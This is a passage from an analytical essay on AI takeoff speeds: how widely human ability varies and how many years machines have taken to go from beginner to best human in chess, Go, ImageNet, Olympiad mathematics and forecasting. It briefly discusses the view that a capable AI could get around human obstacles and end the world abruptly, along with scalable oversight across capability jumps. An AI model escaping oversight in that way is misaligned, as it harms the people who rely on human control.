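Slow adoption spreads the switches from workers to machines over more years, but it also makes each switch larger. If machines gain 500 points a year and a firm needs five years after parity to reorganise, the machine will be 2,500 points better than the worker it replaces by the time the firm switches.

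Yudkowsky accepts much the same delays. He points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes so much longer. But he expects world output to stay on its usual trend only until some AI is capable enough to get around the obstacles, and then the world to end abruptly. So the disagreement is partly about whether the obstacles would stop a sufficiently capable AI. Kapoor and Narayanan think people can keep AI under oversight at any level of capability, but they concede that they could be wrong about AI improving itself, and that self-improvement might bring some discontinuities in impact.

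### Gradual progress can still be fast

Many people who expect gradual progress still expect a turbulent few decades. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year.

Gradual technical progress can also stay almost invisible in economic figures for a long time. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy in which the part driven by AI starts at 1% of the total and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. The whole economy grows by 4% in the first year, 10% in the fourth and 37% in the seventh. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but this has little effect on total output until AI is a large part of the economy.

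Machines may also improve faster over time if AI speeds up AI research. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the later stages would then take much less time than otherwise expected. If the yearly gain in the 33-year example rises from 50 points to 500, growing by the same percentage with every point gained, the passage takes about 13 years. Machines take ten of those years to win half of the pairings and only three more to reach 95%.

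*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* notes that if progress is fast but has no jump, people could still use a slightly weaker AI to help supervise each stronger one. This would probably fail across a large jump, because the supervisor would be too far behind.

### What would settle the disagreement

In the model of many thresholds, the length of the transition depends on the spread across people and tasks divided by the speed at which machines improve. Doubling the spread has the same effect as halving the speed. So neither the spread nor the speed is enough on its own to show whether change will be slow or come as a step. Both vary from task to task, and researchers can measure them.

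It is harder to say how tasks combine into jobs. The model adds them up, so a machine that is better than humans at nine tasks out of ten gets nine-tenths of the work. But if failing at the tenth task means the machine can't do the job, it may earn nothing until it masters that task, and the thresholds again fall close together.

The formula max(h, m) compares one person with one machine. It ignores what each costs and the fact that a machine's owner can usually run many copies of it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows in a formal model that relative price decides who gets hired, so people can keep their jobs even when AI is more productive at every task. If a person is half as productive as the machine at her best task but costs a quarter as much, an employer still does better by hiring her for it. She can lose that job if the machine becomes cheaper, even if it becomes no more capable.

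## How wide the range of human ability is

AI Impacts' first reply to the human-competition argument, that people differ in skill, depends on how far apart they really are.

### Where Einstein belongs on the scale

Yudkowsky thinks human intelligence spans a narrow range compared with that of possible minds. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he contrasts the scale that people seem to use in everyday life, which runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, with one he prefers. His scale places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end and extends right towards imaginary minds such as a computer the size of a planet. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that any genetic differences between them are minor "engine tweaks". The village idiot's brain differs far more from a chimpanzee's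 than from Einstein's.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias, where the essay first appeared, objected that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Placing two people close together because they share these parts would therefore mean placing the mouse close to Einstein as well.

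The diagram compares the human range with what lies above it and what lies below. The space above has little bearing on the human-competition argument, because machines could take fifty years to get from the village idiot to Einstein however much room there was beyond Einstein. The space below matters more, because if machines took decades to get from mouse to village idiot and the human range is tiny by comparison, they should cross it quickly.

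AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* takes the opposite view, that the human range is large compared with the range of ability below it. On most tasks, people are spread all the way from those who can do nothing at all to world champions, and the best are often many times better than the mediocre. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Most of these researchers and students were presumably already above average, so the gap across the whole population should be larger still.

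These examples vary in quality. A Putnam score of zero shows that the questions were too hard for that student, who probably knows more mathematics than most people. The same students would have scored much closer together on an easier paper. AI Impacts also mentions programmers who are ten times as productive as others, but notes that people dispute the figure. AI Impacts doesn't know how common such large gaps are, or how much of them comes from intelligence and how much from practice.

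### What the measurements show

The psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, tried to settle the matter with data. For *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) he collected about ninety studies, with samples from around 200 people to nearly 100,000. In each he divided the score of the 999th person in every thousand by that of the 2nd. A review by William Stephenson, another psychologist, lists some of the results:

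| Capacity | High score ÷ low score |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient (IQ) | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning task | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they usually believe. His conclusion is the best statistical support for the narrow view, but his ratios understate the human range because his method leaves out the top one in a thousand people. In a population of eight billion, that is eight million people, probably including every world champion and Nobel laureate.

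Stephenson agreed that the range was narrower than most people imagine, but suspected that Wechsler would have found very different figures for mental abilities if he had looked further. On an intelligence test that some 400 applicants to University College London took each year, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. Testing a wider range of people could raise the ratio into the hundreds, because each question had a time limit and the slowest people would rarely finish one in time.

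Studies of what people produce at work avoid some of these problems, because output has a natural zero. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, estimated the standard deviation of workers' output as a percentage of the average. They corrected for measurement error, which makes workers look more different than they are, and for the fact that people already in a job are more alike than those who might apply. The first two columns below give their results. The others compare a worker one standard deviation above average with one who is one below, and show how long a machine would take to rise from the lower level to the higher if its output grew by 10% a year.

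| Complexity of job | Standard deviation | Better worker ÷ worse worker | Time at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.5 | 4 years |
| Medium | 32% | 1.9 | 7 years |
| High | 48% | 2.8 | 11 years |

Sales jobs had considerably larger spreads than these. If output follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of workers fall between the two levels, so these times cover only the middle of the range. At this pace, crossing that middle range still takes years. A machine that doubled its output every year would need only about a year and a half to cross it in the most complex jobs.

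In creative and entrepreneurial work, a few people can account for much of the total output. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) reviews the evidence. Among scientists with long careers, the most prolific 1% write 4% of the papers, and the most cited 1% get about 7% of the citations. Among companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the market value.

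For simpler jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, Daniel and Todd say that the best 1% produce 3% to 3.7% of the output. This appears to be a mistake. On a bell curve, the best 1% are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With Hunter and colleagues' figures of 19% and 32%, they would produce 1.5% and 1.9% of the output, half of what Daniel and Todd report. Daniel and Todd do warn that they hadn't checked every number thoroughly. They also say that the best cooks' share of output is not very different from the share of papers that the most prolific scientists write. With the corrected figure, the scientists' share is about twice the cooks' share.

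Some organisational psychologists have studied whether performance in ordinary jobs follows a bell curve or has a "heavy tail", meaning that a few stars produce a disproportionate share of the total. Daniel and Todd give these studies little weight because they doubt the statistical methods. They are confident only that heavy tails occur in many fields and that some are far heavier than others.

### Large differences in output from small differences in ability

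A start-up's market value also depends on luck, timing and how much money its founders could raise, so it is a poor measure of how much more able one founder is than another. But luck can't explain all differences in success, because scientists' past citations predict their future ones, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later success in mathematics.

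Wechsler thought small differences in capacity could produce vast differences in achievement, and according to Stephenson, he applied this to genius. For example, suppose a scientist's output depends on five abilities multiplied together, such as choosing a problem and designing an experiment. Someone who is 60% better than a colleague at all five will produce about ten times as much (1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5), which is the gap Shockley found.

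A machine that improved by 10% a year at all five would increase its output by 61% a year, and so would get from the worse scientist's level to the better one's in about five years. Machines could therefore cross a tenfold range of output quickly, which weakens AI Impacts' use of Shockley's data. Output still wouldn't jump when a machine overtook the best scientist, because a machine 2% worse at all five would already produce 90% as much.

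### Why the size of the gap depends on the scale

Dividing one score by another makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the thing being measured. Suppose the coolest healthy person has a temperature of 36 °C and the warmest 37.4 °C. The ratio is 1.04 in Celsius but about 1.005 in kelvins, where zero means no heat. Changing the scale makes the range seem nearly nine-tenths smaller, although the people are the same.

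IQ has the same problem. Test makers chose the average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 by convention. On that scale, people three standard deviations above and below the average score 145 and 55, a ratio of 2.6. If the test makers had chosen 500 and 100 instead, the same two people would score 800 and 200, a ratio of four. This undermines an argument by one contributor to the forum discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* that nobody can be much more than twice as intelligent as the average person, because the most extreme person alive should be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, with an IQ of about 196. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, objects to the underlying idea that intelligence is a capacity like the volume of a skull.

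AI Impacts puts chess beginners at a rating of around 800 and the world champion at around 2800. Chess ratings have no true zero, so the ratio of these ratings doesn't show how many times better the champion is. The 2,000-point difference means that a beginner could expect to score about one point in every 100,000 games against the champion. The range of human ability in chess is therefore very wide by the standard that matters in a contest.

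Even when a measure has a true zero, the size of the human range can depend on whether we compare scores by subtracting or dividing. Another contributor to the forum discussion found a study of how many attempts animals and people needed to learn to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 attempts, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best human group needed 138. The difference between monkeys and children (710 attempts) is slightly larger than the difference between the children and the best group (622). But if we compare ratios, the children learned about twice as fast as the monkeys, while the best group learned five and a half times as fast as the children. This is only one study, and it compares people of different ages, but it shows how Yudkowsky and AI Impacts could both find support in the same data.

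### Practice or talent

Matthew Barnett argues in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) that much of the dispute confuses competence with the ability to learn. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, has played for several hours a day since he was five. Most people have hardly practised at all, so his enormous lead doesn't show that he learns enormously faster. Barnett suggests that people with the same background and motivation would learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. He later weakened this claim, accepting that people learn at very unequal rates but arguing that their performance varies even more.

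Training also changes the range. Barnett quotes the educator Sal Khan, who estimates that about 15% of people in Western Europe could read 400 years ago, whereas nearly everyone can today. Schooling brought most people up to a level that only a small minority used to reach. But AI Impacts says that some pupils have to work ten times as hard as others to pass the same classes. If so, people differ in more than how much they have practised. The largest ratio in Wechsler's list above is also for learning.

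Employers mostly pay for competence. A company that needs accounts done this week gains little from a machine that could learn accounting as fast as a bright graduate but hasn't learned it yet. A machine can also overtake people without learning as efficiently as they do. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo overtook the champion Lee Sedol even though it needed about a hundred million games to reach his level. Lee had played about 50,000, according to Barnett, so AlphaGo needed 2,000 times as much practice. The relevant range for the human-competition argument is therefore usually the wide range of trained skill.

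### Broken parts and better designs

The gap in performance between two people is also different from the gap in the effort needed to build machines that match them. Yudkowsky infers from the similarity of human brains that the gap in effort must be small. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replies with the example of a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some can do several hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car may simply have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to repair because nearly all the design work for a fast car is already in it. Someone building a car from scratch could match that slow car and still be two centuries of engineering away from matching the fastest.

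People may differ for a similar reason. Every generation brings new genetic mutations, many of them harmful, and natural selection gradually removes them. A simple model shows how this produces a range. Suppose each child has one new mutation that harms the brain, on average, and selection removes 1% of such mutations per generation. The number builds up until removals match arrivals:

average number per person = new mutations per generation ÷ fraction removed = 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100

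If people carry an average of 100 harmful mutations and chance alone decides who has more or fewer, the standard deviation is about √100 = 10, so most people have between 80 and 120. If each mutation reduces ability by 1%, a person with 80 is about 50% more able than a person with 120. These numbers are invented, but they don't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain. Grace grants that the inference would be sounder if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

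One reader objected that computers might quickly become better examples of the same design. Grace answered that the best existing AI is by definition the best that anyone has managed to build, and that it would be strange for developers to have an excellent design but only broken copies. Her answer is less convincing for systems that developers improve by giving much the same design more hardware or training. If people's abilities differ partly because of brain size, as AI Impacts' discussion of brain scaling suggests, engineers may be able to cross some of the human range by spending more money.

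Harmful mutations can't fully explain why people's abilities differ. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that general damage, such as less efficient neurons, should make someone worse at nearly everything. Such damage doesn't explain why one person draws superbly and another of similar general intelligence can't draw at all.

The mutation argument removes Yudkowsky's reason for expecting machines to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that they will cross it slowly. If human variation is weak evidence of engineering difficulty, machines won't necessarily need many years to cross even a wide range of performance. AI Impacts accepts this and bases its estimate of the pace on how long machines have actually taken, which in its examples is mostly decades.

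### Alexander's explanations

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, had found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he saw Grace's evidence from chess and other fields. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he tries to reconcile the two, starting with harmful mutations. He worries that mutations don't solve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. His objection is fair if mutations have to explain why machines took so long. But they still explain why people with similar brains can perform very differently, which is enough to support Grace's argument.

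Alexander next suggests that human brains are poorly suited to tasks like chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks to do her homework, but it performs only a couple of operations a second, however powerful the computer is. Most people may play chess in a similarly indirect way, while a few can use much more of their brain's power. A beginner would then be close to the worst possible player, and the human range would cover nearly everything from there to the top.

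His own counterexample is driving, which relies on vision and movement, the things brains should be built for. Yet his impression was that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst and best human drivers. So the explanation seems good for chess and mental arithmetic, but it can't account for every case where machines pass slowly through the human range. A remark in Yudkowsky's essay supports it for arithmetic. He says that people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

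A third possibility is that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that their average falls within the human range. Alexander thinks this is no doubt true but is surprised that the average lands there so often. A commenter on his post offers the good answer that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance. Nobody holds a contest in compiling spreadsheets, which the computer would win, or in political charm, which it would have lost at that time. The explanation works with that correction, but it is more about machines than about how much people differ.

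Alexander thinks the best explanation for the data is that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is enormous. He imagines an animal IQ scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level and kept gaining four points a year, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's, 37 or 38 of them within the human range.

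He tries to replace the imaginary measure with a real one, the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain with the size of its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The ratio between the chimpanzee and mouse scores is larger than the ratio between the human and chimpanzee scores, but the difference is smaller. Brain volume is a slightly clearer measure. It ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The gap between the largest and smallest human brains is therefore about four-fifths of the gap between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain.

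Brain volume is a weak guide to intelligence, as Alexander himself says. AI Impacts also doubts that humans owe their success mainly to individual brains, since language lets people share inventions. If sharing explains much of that success, the gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees may be smaller than their achievements suggest, which leaves less room for a vast range of human ability. Alexander's explanation is possible but untested. Even if it is right, progress may not be slow, because evolution's large, quick gain would suggest that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

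### Is the range narrow in any ability that matters everywhere?

AI Impacts would reconsider if there were a narrow but widely important ability, and the obvious candidate is general intelligence, which covers reasoning, planning and learning quickly. According to Lubinski (2018), in *Mapping the Outer Envelope of Intelligence*, it accounts for around half of what different measures of intellectual ability have in common. It is therefore important in many tasks, but people of equal general intelligence can still differ a lot in particular skills.

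Nobody has shown that the range of general intelligence is very narrow. IQ scores can't show this because the scale has no true zero. The best data on work suggest the opposite, because output varies more in jobs that demand more thinking. Some of that variation may come from small differences multiplied together, so the evidence is not conclusive. But Yudkowsky's anatomical argument is too weak to outweigh that evidence, and AI Impacts' original judgement about general intelligence seems right.

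Abilities that hardly anyone regards as talents are a more promising candidate. Most healthy adults can recognise a cat, follow a conversation and find their way around a kitchen with so few mistakes that few could be much better than the rest. AI Impacts points out that some people can barely recognise a cat, but employers seldom have to choose between such a person and a machine, so the range among people who might do the job is much narrower than the full human range. A machine that became slightly better than a typical adult at one of these tasks could pass most of the workforce at almost the same time. Its value would rise sharply only if it could already do the rest of the job.

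## How long machines have taken to pass from beginner to best human

The best evidence about how fast machines cross the human range comes from past tasks for which we know roughly when a machine first matched human beginners and when one first beat the best living person.

The time machines take to go from beginner to best human is counted from the first machine to reach beginner level, whoever built it. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed only hours of practice against itself to surpass people at chess. A contributor to *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* doesn't count this as a quick crossing of the human range, since the first programs to play chess at a poor human level had appeared decades earlier.

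### Seven crossings up to 2020

AI Impacts has tried to estimate the dates of six of the seven crossings below. The seventh, for a form of poker, comes from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that used the same template.

| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: rating of about 800 | 2006: rating above Kasparov's | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987: better than beginners | 2017: beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
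| Draughts | About 1956: beats novices | 1994: draws six games with the world champion | About 38, at least 33 |
| StarCraft (video game) | 1998: beats new players | 2018: beats a strong professional | About 21 |
| Limit hold'em poker | 1997: better than average | 2015: unbeatable | 18 |
| Naming pictures (ImageNet) | 2012: beats a typical untrained person | 2015: beats a trained person | 3 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | 1996: just below specialists | 2016: level with specialists or slightly better | 10 or 20 |

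Chess has the best records. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) ends the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list and the highest-rated human, Kasparov, had 2851. Programs had gained about 43 points a year since 1957, starting from 800. That starting figure comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The end date is also debatable, since the crossing could be said to end with Deep Blue's victory in 1997. It took 40 years if measured from 1957 to 1997, and at least 56 if it began by 1950 and ended in 2006, so it lasted decades either way.

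The records for Go are poorer, because early programs didn't play in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The end date is more certain. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017, and by October a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the May version. By the Elo formula, the new version was about 363 points stronger, so Ke Jie could have matched it only if he were that much stronger than the version that beat him.

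AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia and notes discrepancies there. Its evidence that Arthur Samuel's program had reached beginner level by 1956 includes a report that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after shareholders saw the program play. Another program, Chinook, became champion in 1994 when Marion Tinsley, the best player in history, withdrew with pancreatic cancer after six draws. So 1994 marks approximate parity, and a clear lead may have come later.

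The evidence for the StarCraft dates is even weaker. Korzekwa (2020) bases the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship series, so better players remained. AlphaStar also played the sequel, StarCraft II, whereas the start date is for the original game. How well it ranks against people also depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than human hands can.

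The poker figure, by contrast, is probably too high. It counts the crossing as complete only with Cepheus, a program whose strategy nobody can beat in the long run, which is a much higher standard than beating the best person. An earlier program, Polaris, narrowly lost to two professionals in 2007 but beat a team of six. If Polaris was already close to the best human players, the upper part of the range took about ten years instead of 18.

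### Two crossings outside games

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and in its best-known test a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. People don't normally compete at this, so AI Impacts had to create its own human range for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Five people tried the test, and their median score was 81%. For the upper end, AI Impacts used the 94.9% scored by the better of two annotators who had studied the categories.

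The program that AI Impacts counts as superhuman got 4.5% wrong. But the annotator judged only 1,500 pictures, which gives the human figure a standard error of almost 0.6 percentage points, about as large as the program's lead. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* adds that around 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. It counts a program as superhuman only once its error rate falls to half the human rate, and so dates the crossing from 2013 to 2017. On either dating, machines needed only a few years. But they passed from a casual first attempt to one person's practised performance. Someone who had trained as long as a chess grandmaster might have stayed ahead longer.

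Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that doctors diagnose from photographs. Johnson says in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that programs took about ten years to go from just below specialist level to slightly above it, but the dates she gives, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. In 1996, a program detected 88% of diseased eyes and correctly cleared 84% of healthy ones, while specialists averaged 82% and 95%. Google's 2016 program reached 97.5% and 93%.

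Averaging the two percentages gives 86% for the 1996 program, 82% for a 2007 program, 78% for a 2013 program and 95% for Google's. Programs presumably didn't get worse for seventeen years, so the teams must have used pictures or definitions of different difficulty. This means we can't use these figures to measure how fast machines improved. They also don't cover the lower part of the human range, because the first program was already close to the level of specialists.

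### Grace's inference to general AI

Five of the seven crossings are games, and by these dates all five took well over a decade. In 2015, before most of these case studies existed, Grace had looked at chess, Go, poker and backgammon, which took about two decades. Translation and driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the human range. The clear exceptions she knew of were easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic and simple kinds of perception, and ImageNet would fit that group. She inferred that a general AI would also need some time to get from the least demanding paid work to AI research. She argued that skills which pass human level at different dates would add up to a gradual change, as in the earlier model of many tasks.

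Grace had doubts about this. The games have enough in common that they could all be exceptions, and progress in them may have come mostly from hardware, while general AI might depend more on better algorithms or more data. She also wondered whether human thinking gains more from extra hardware than chess programs do, and made a rough calculation from the size of people's brains:

- The standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
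- Brain size has a correlation of about 1/3 with intelligence, so a doubling would go with an increase of about two standard deviations in intelligence.
- One standard deviation of chess skill is about 300 Elo points. If intelligence accounts for half of the differences in chess skill, two standard deviations of it are worth about 300 points.

Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 rating points when their hardware doubles. At that rate, they would need 33 to 67 doublings to cross the 2,000 points between a beginner and the world champion. A system that gained 300 points per doubling would need about seven. If hardware doubled every two years and nothing else improved, the chess programs would take at least 67 years and the other system about 13.

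Grace calls each of these correlations problematic. The largest problem may be how far she extrapolates them. They come from people whose brains differ in size by perhaps a fifth, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if a brain doubled in size. Still, the calculation shows how a crossing could be several times faster with a different kind of machine, even if nobody increased spending on hardware.

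A reader of her post objected, much as Barnett does, that the distance from beginner to champion mixes intelligence with training. The reader compares this to a language model trained on general text and then on British history. The history training might improve its history answers as much as twenty years of general progress in AI would, but this wouldn't make the range of general ability wide. The reader would rather hold special training constant, perhaps at none, and see how fast better general models pass people.

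This is a good reason not to read 49 years as the time between an average mind and a brilliant one. It matters less for the human-competition argument, since employers mostly pay for trained skill. But they also don't usually consider beginners. According to one of AI Impacts' sources, professional level in chess is a rating of about 2200. At the average pace of 43 points a year, programs would have needed 16 years to reach Rybka's rating from there, only a third of the 49 years.

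### Olympiad mathematics

Since about 2024, general-purpose language models and systems built on them have provided something closer to the test that Grace's reader wanted. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a convenient example because hundreds of school pupils sit the same paper, which has six problems worth seven points each. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), Google's systems solved four of the problems in 2024, enough for a silver medal, though they took two to three days. The organisers give medals to about half the contestants, with roughly one gold for every two silvers and three bronzes, so a silver-medal score is in about the top quarter. AI had therefore passed the median contestant by 2024 at the latest.

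Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 Olympiad. This put them at the threshold for gold, in roughly the top tenth of contestants. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. AI went from the top quarter in 2024 to a tie with the top 1% in 2026.

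The 2026 scores come from the companies themselves, although Xiaohongshu says the olympiad's organisers did the grading. The investor Deedy Das also reported full marks for four models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. He ran this test privately and AI agents graded the answers, according to *Premieră mondială* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. His result deserves less weight, since an AI grader may accept a proof that an experienced human marker would reject.

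The olympiad measures only part of the human range. Each country sends its best pupils, so even a contestant with a low score is probably better at such problems than nearly everyone else. The contestants are also under 20 and don't include the best living mathematicians. The maximum score is 42, so a machine that only just solved the last problem would get the same score as one that solved every problem easily. Poker has a similar gap at the lower end. Developers almost always tested their programs against professionals, so *AI Performance on Human Tasks* could not determine when programs passed weak players.

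### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments cover more of the range from beginner to best human. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which members of the public, AI systems and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments) estimate the probability of future events. Accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

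In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that models had overtaken the public, whose median forecast had been second only to the superforecasters a year earlier. The best model still trailed the superforecasters, scoring 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If both reports are right, AI took between nine and about 21 months to get from the level of the typical member of the public to that of the typical superforecaster.

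The claim of parity has serious critics. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it estimates how those people would do on today's questions, and warns that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

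It also suggests that the AI systems may be copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench up to August 2026 and found none that reliably beat the price it had received. The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters' median came closest, but someone who repeated the price would have done about as well as either. A tie on these questions is therefore weak evidence that the machine's judgement equals the human's.

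Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of an old human baseline by running new contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots. It scores each question by the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals', so zero is a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the full series:

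| Contest | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

At a score of −20, the bots typically gave the true outcome about four-fifths of the probability the professionals did. The latest gap is less than 1% and could easily be due to chance. But four of the ten professionals did better than every bot, so the best human forecasters may still be slightly ahead.

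Machines look better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to anyone. A system from the start-up Preseen came third in spring 2026, and on 5 September an AI won the summer Cup, with others in second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. With hundreds of entrants, third place is in about the top 1%. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof of equality. When many similar bots enter, one may also come first by luck, even if none is better than the best person.

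AI seems to have passed the median member of the public between late 2024 and late 2025 and to have reached roughly the top 1% in 2026. It is still uncertain whether it has passed the best person. The human standard may also be rising, because top forecasters now use AI for research, so "human" scores in 2026 partly reflect AI's help.

### Whether crossings have become shorter

Comparing 49 years for chess with two for olympiad mathematics is misleading, because the chess figure starts with beginners. A fairer comparison starts chess at professional level, which gives 16 years, or at a rating of 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, which gives seven. Two years is still much less than either, so the difference in starting points explains only part of the speed-up.

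A second problem is that we can only time crossings that have finished. Suppose every crossing took thirty years. One that began in 1957 would have ended in 1987 and appear in the records, but one that began in 2015 would be missing until 2045. Any crossing that began recently and has already finished must have been quick. In the table above, ImageNet has both the latest start and the shortest time, which would tend to happen even if the general pace had never changed. Grace saw translation and driving moving slowly through the human range in 2015, but they had no end dates then, so they couldn't have appeared in such a table.

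News coverage adds to the problem, since a machine that wins a tournament gets more attention than one that keeps finishing far down the rankings. To correct for this, a study would have to choose a set of tasks in advance, record when machines reached beginner level at each, and count the tasks where they have not yet reached the level of the best human along with those where they have. None of the case studies does this.

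Some evidence suggests that the speed-up is real despite this selection. Grace's exceptions in 2015 were nearly all narrow tasks, and solving Olympiad problems and forecasting world events are much less narrow than naming pictures. The same general models also improved in both fields at about the same time, although systems with extra forecasting tools did best. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. For work that consists of reading and reasoning, it now looks possible for machines to cross the upper part of the human range in one or two years, so decades are a poor guide. Neither field is evidence about manual tasks or tasks whose results cannot be judged quickly and clearly.

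### Whether any crossing was a jump

Machines can cross the human range in two years and still follow a steady trend. Their Olympiad results have improved by one problem a year, from four in 2024 to five in 2025 and six in 2026. By AI Impacts' formula, the perfect score is a discontinuity of zero years, meaning it came no earlier than the trend predicted. Three points are a very short trend, the problems change every year, and a larger jump couldn't have shown up because there was no seventh problem. But nothing in these results suggests that machines passed the contestants in a sudden jump.

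Forecasting also stayed close to its trend on ForecastBench. The best models' Brier scores improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The remaining gap to superforecasters was 0.017, about one more year of progress, and the institute projected parity for November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. The announcement in July came four months before the projected date, well within that range. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027.

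The Metaculus contests are harder to interpret. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the bots gained almost 19 points on the professionals, after a year in which they had, if anything, fallen further behind. This looks like a jump, but there was no earlier upward trend to compare it with, and the early scores have margins of error of about ten points either way. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. The near tie in summer 2026 is compatible with that date or a somewhat earlier one.

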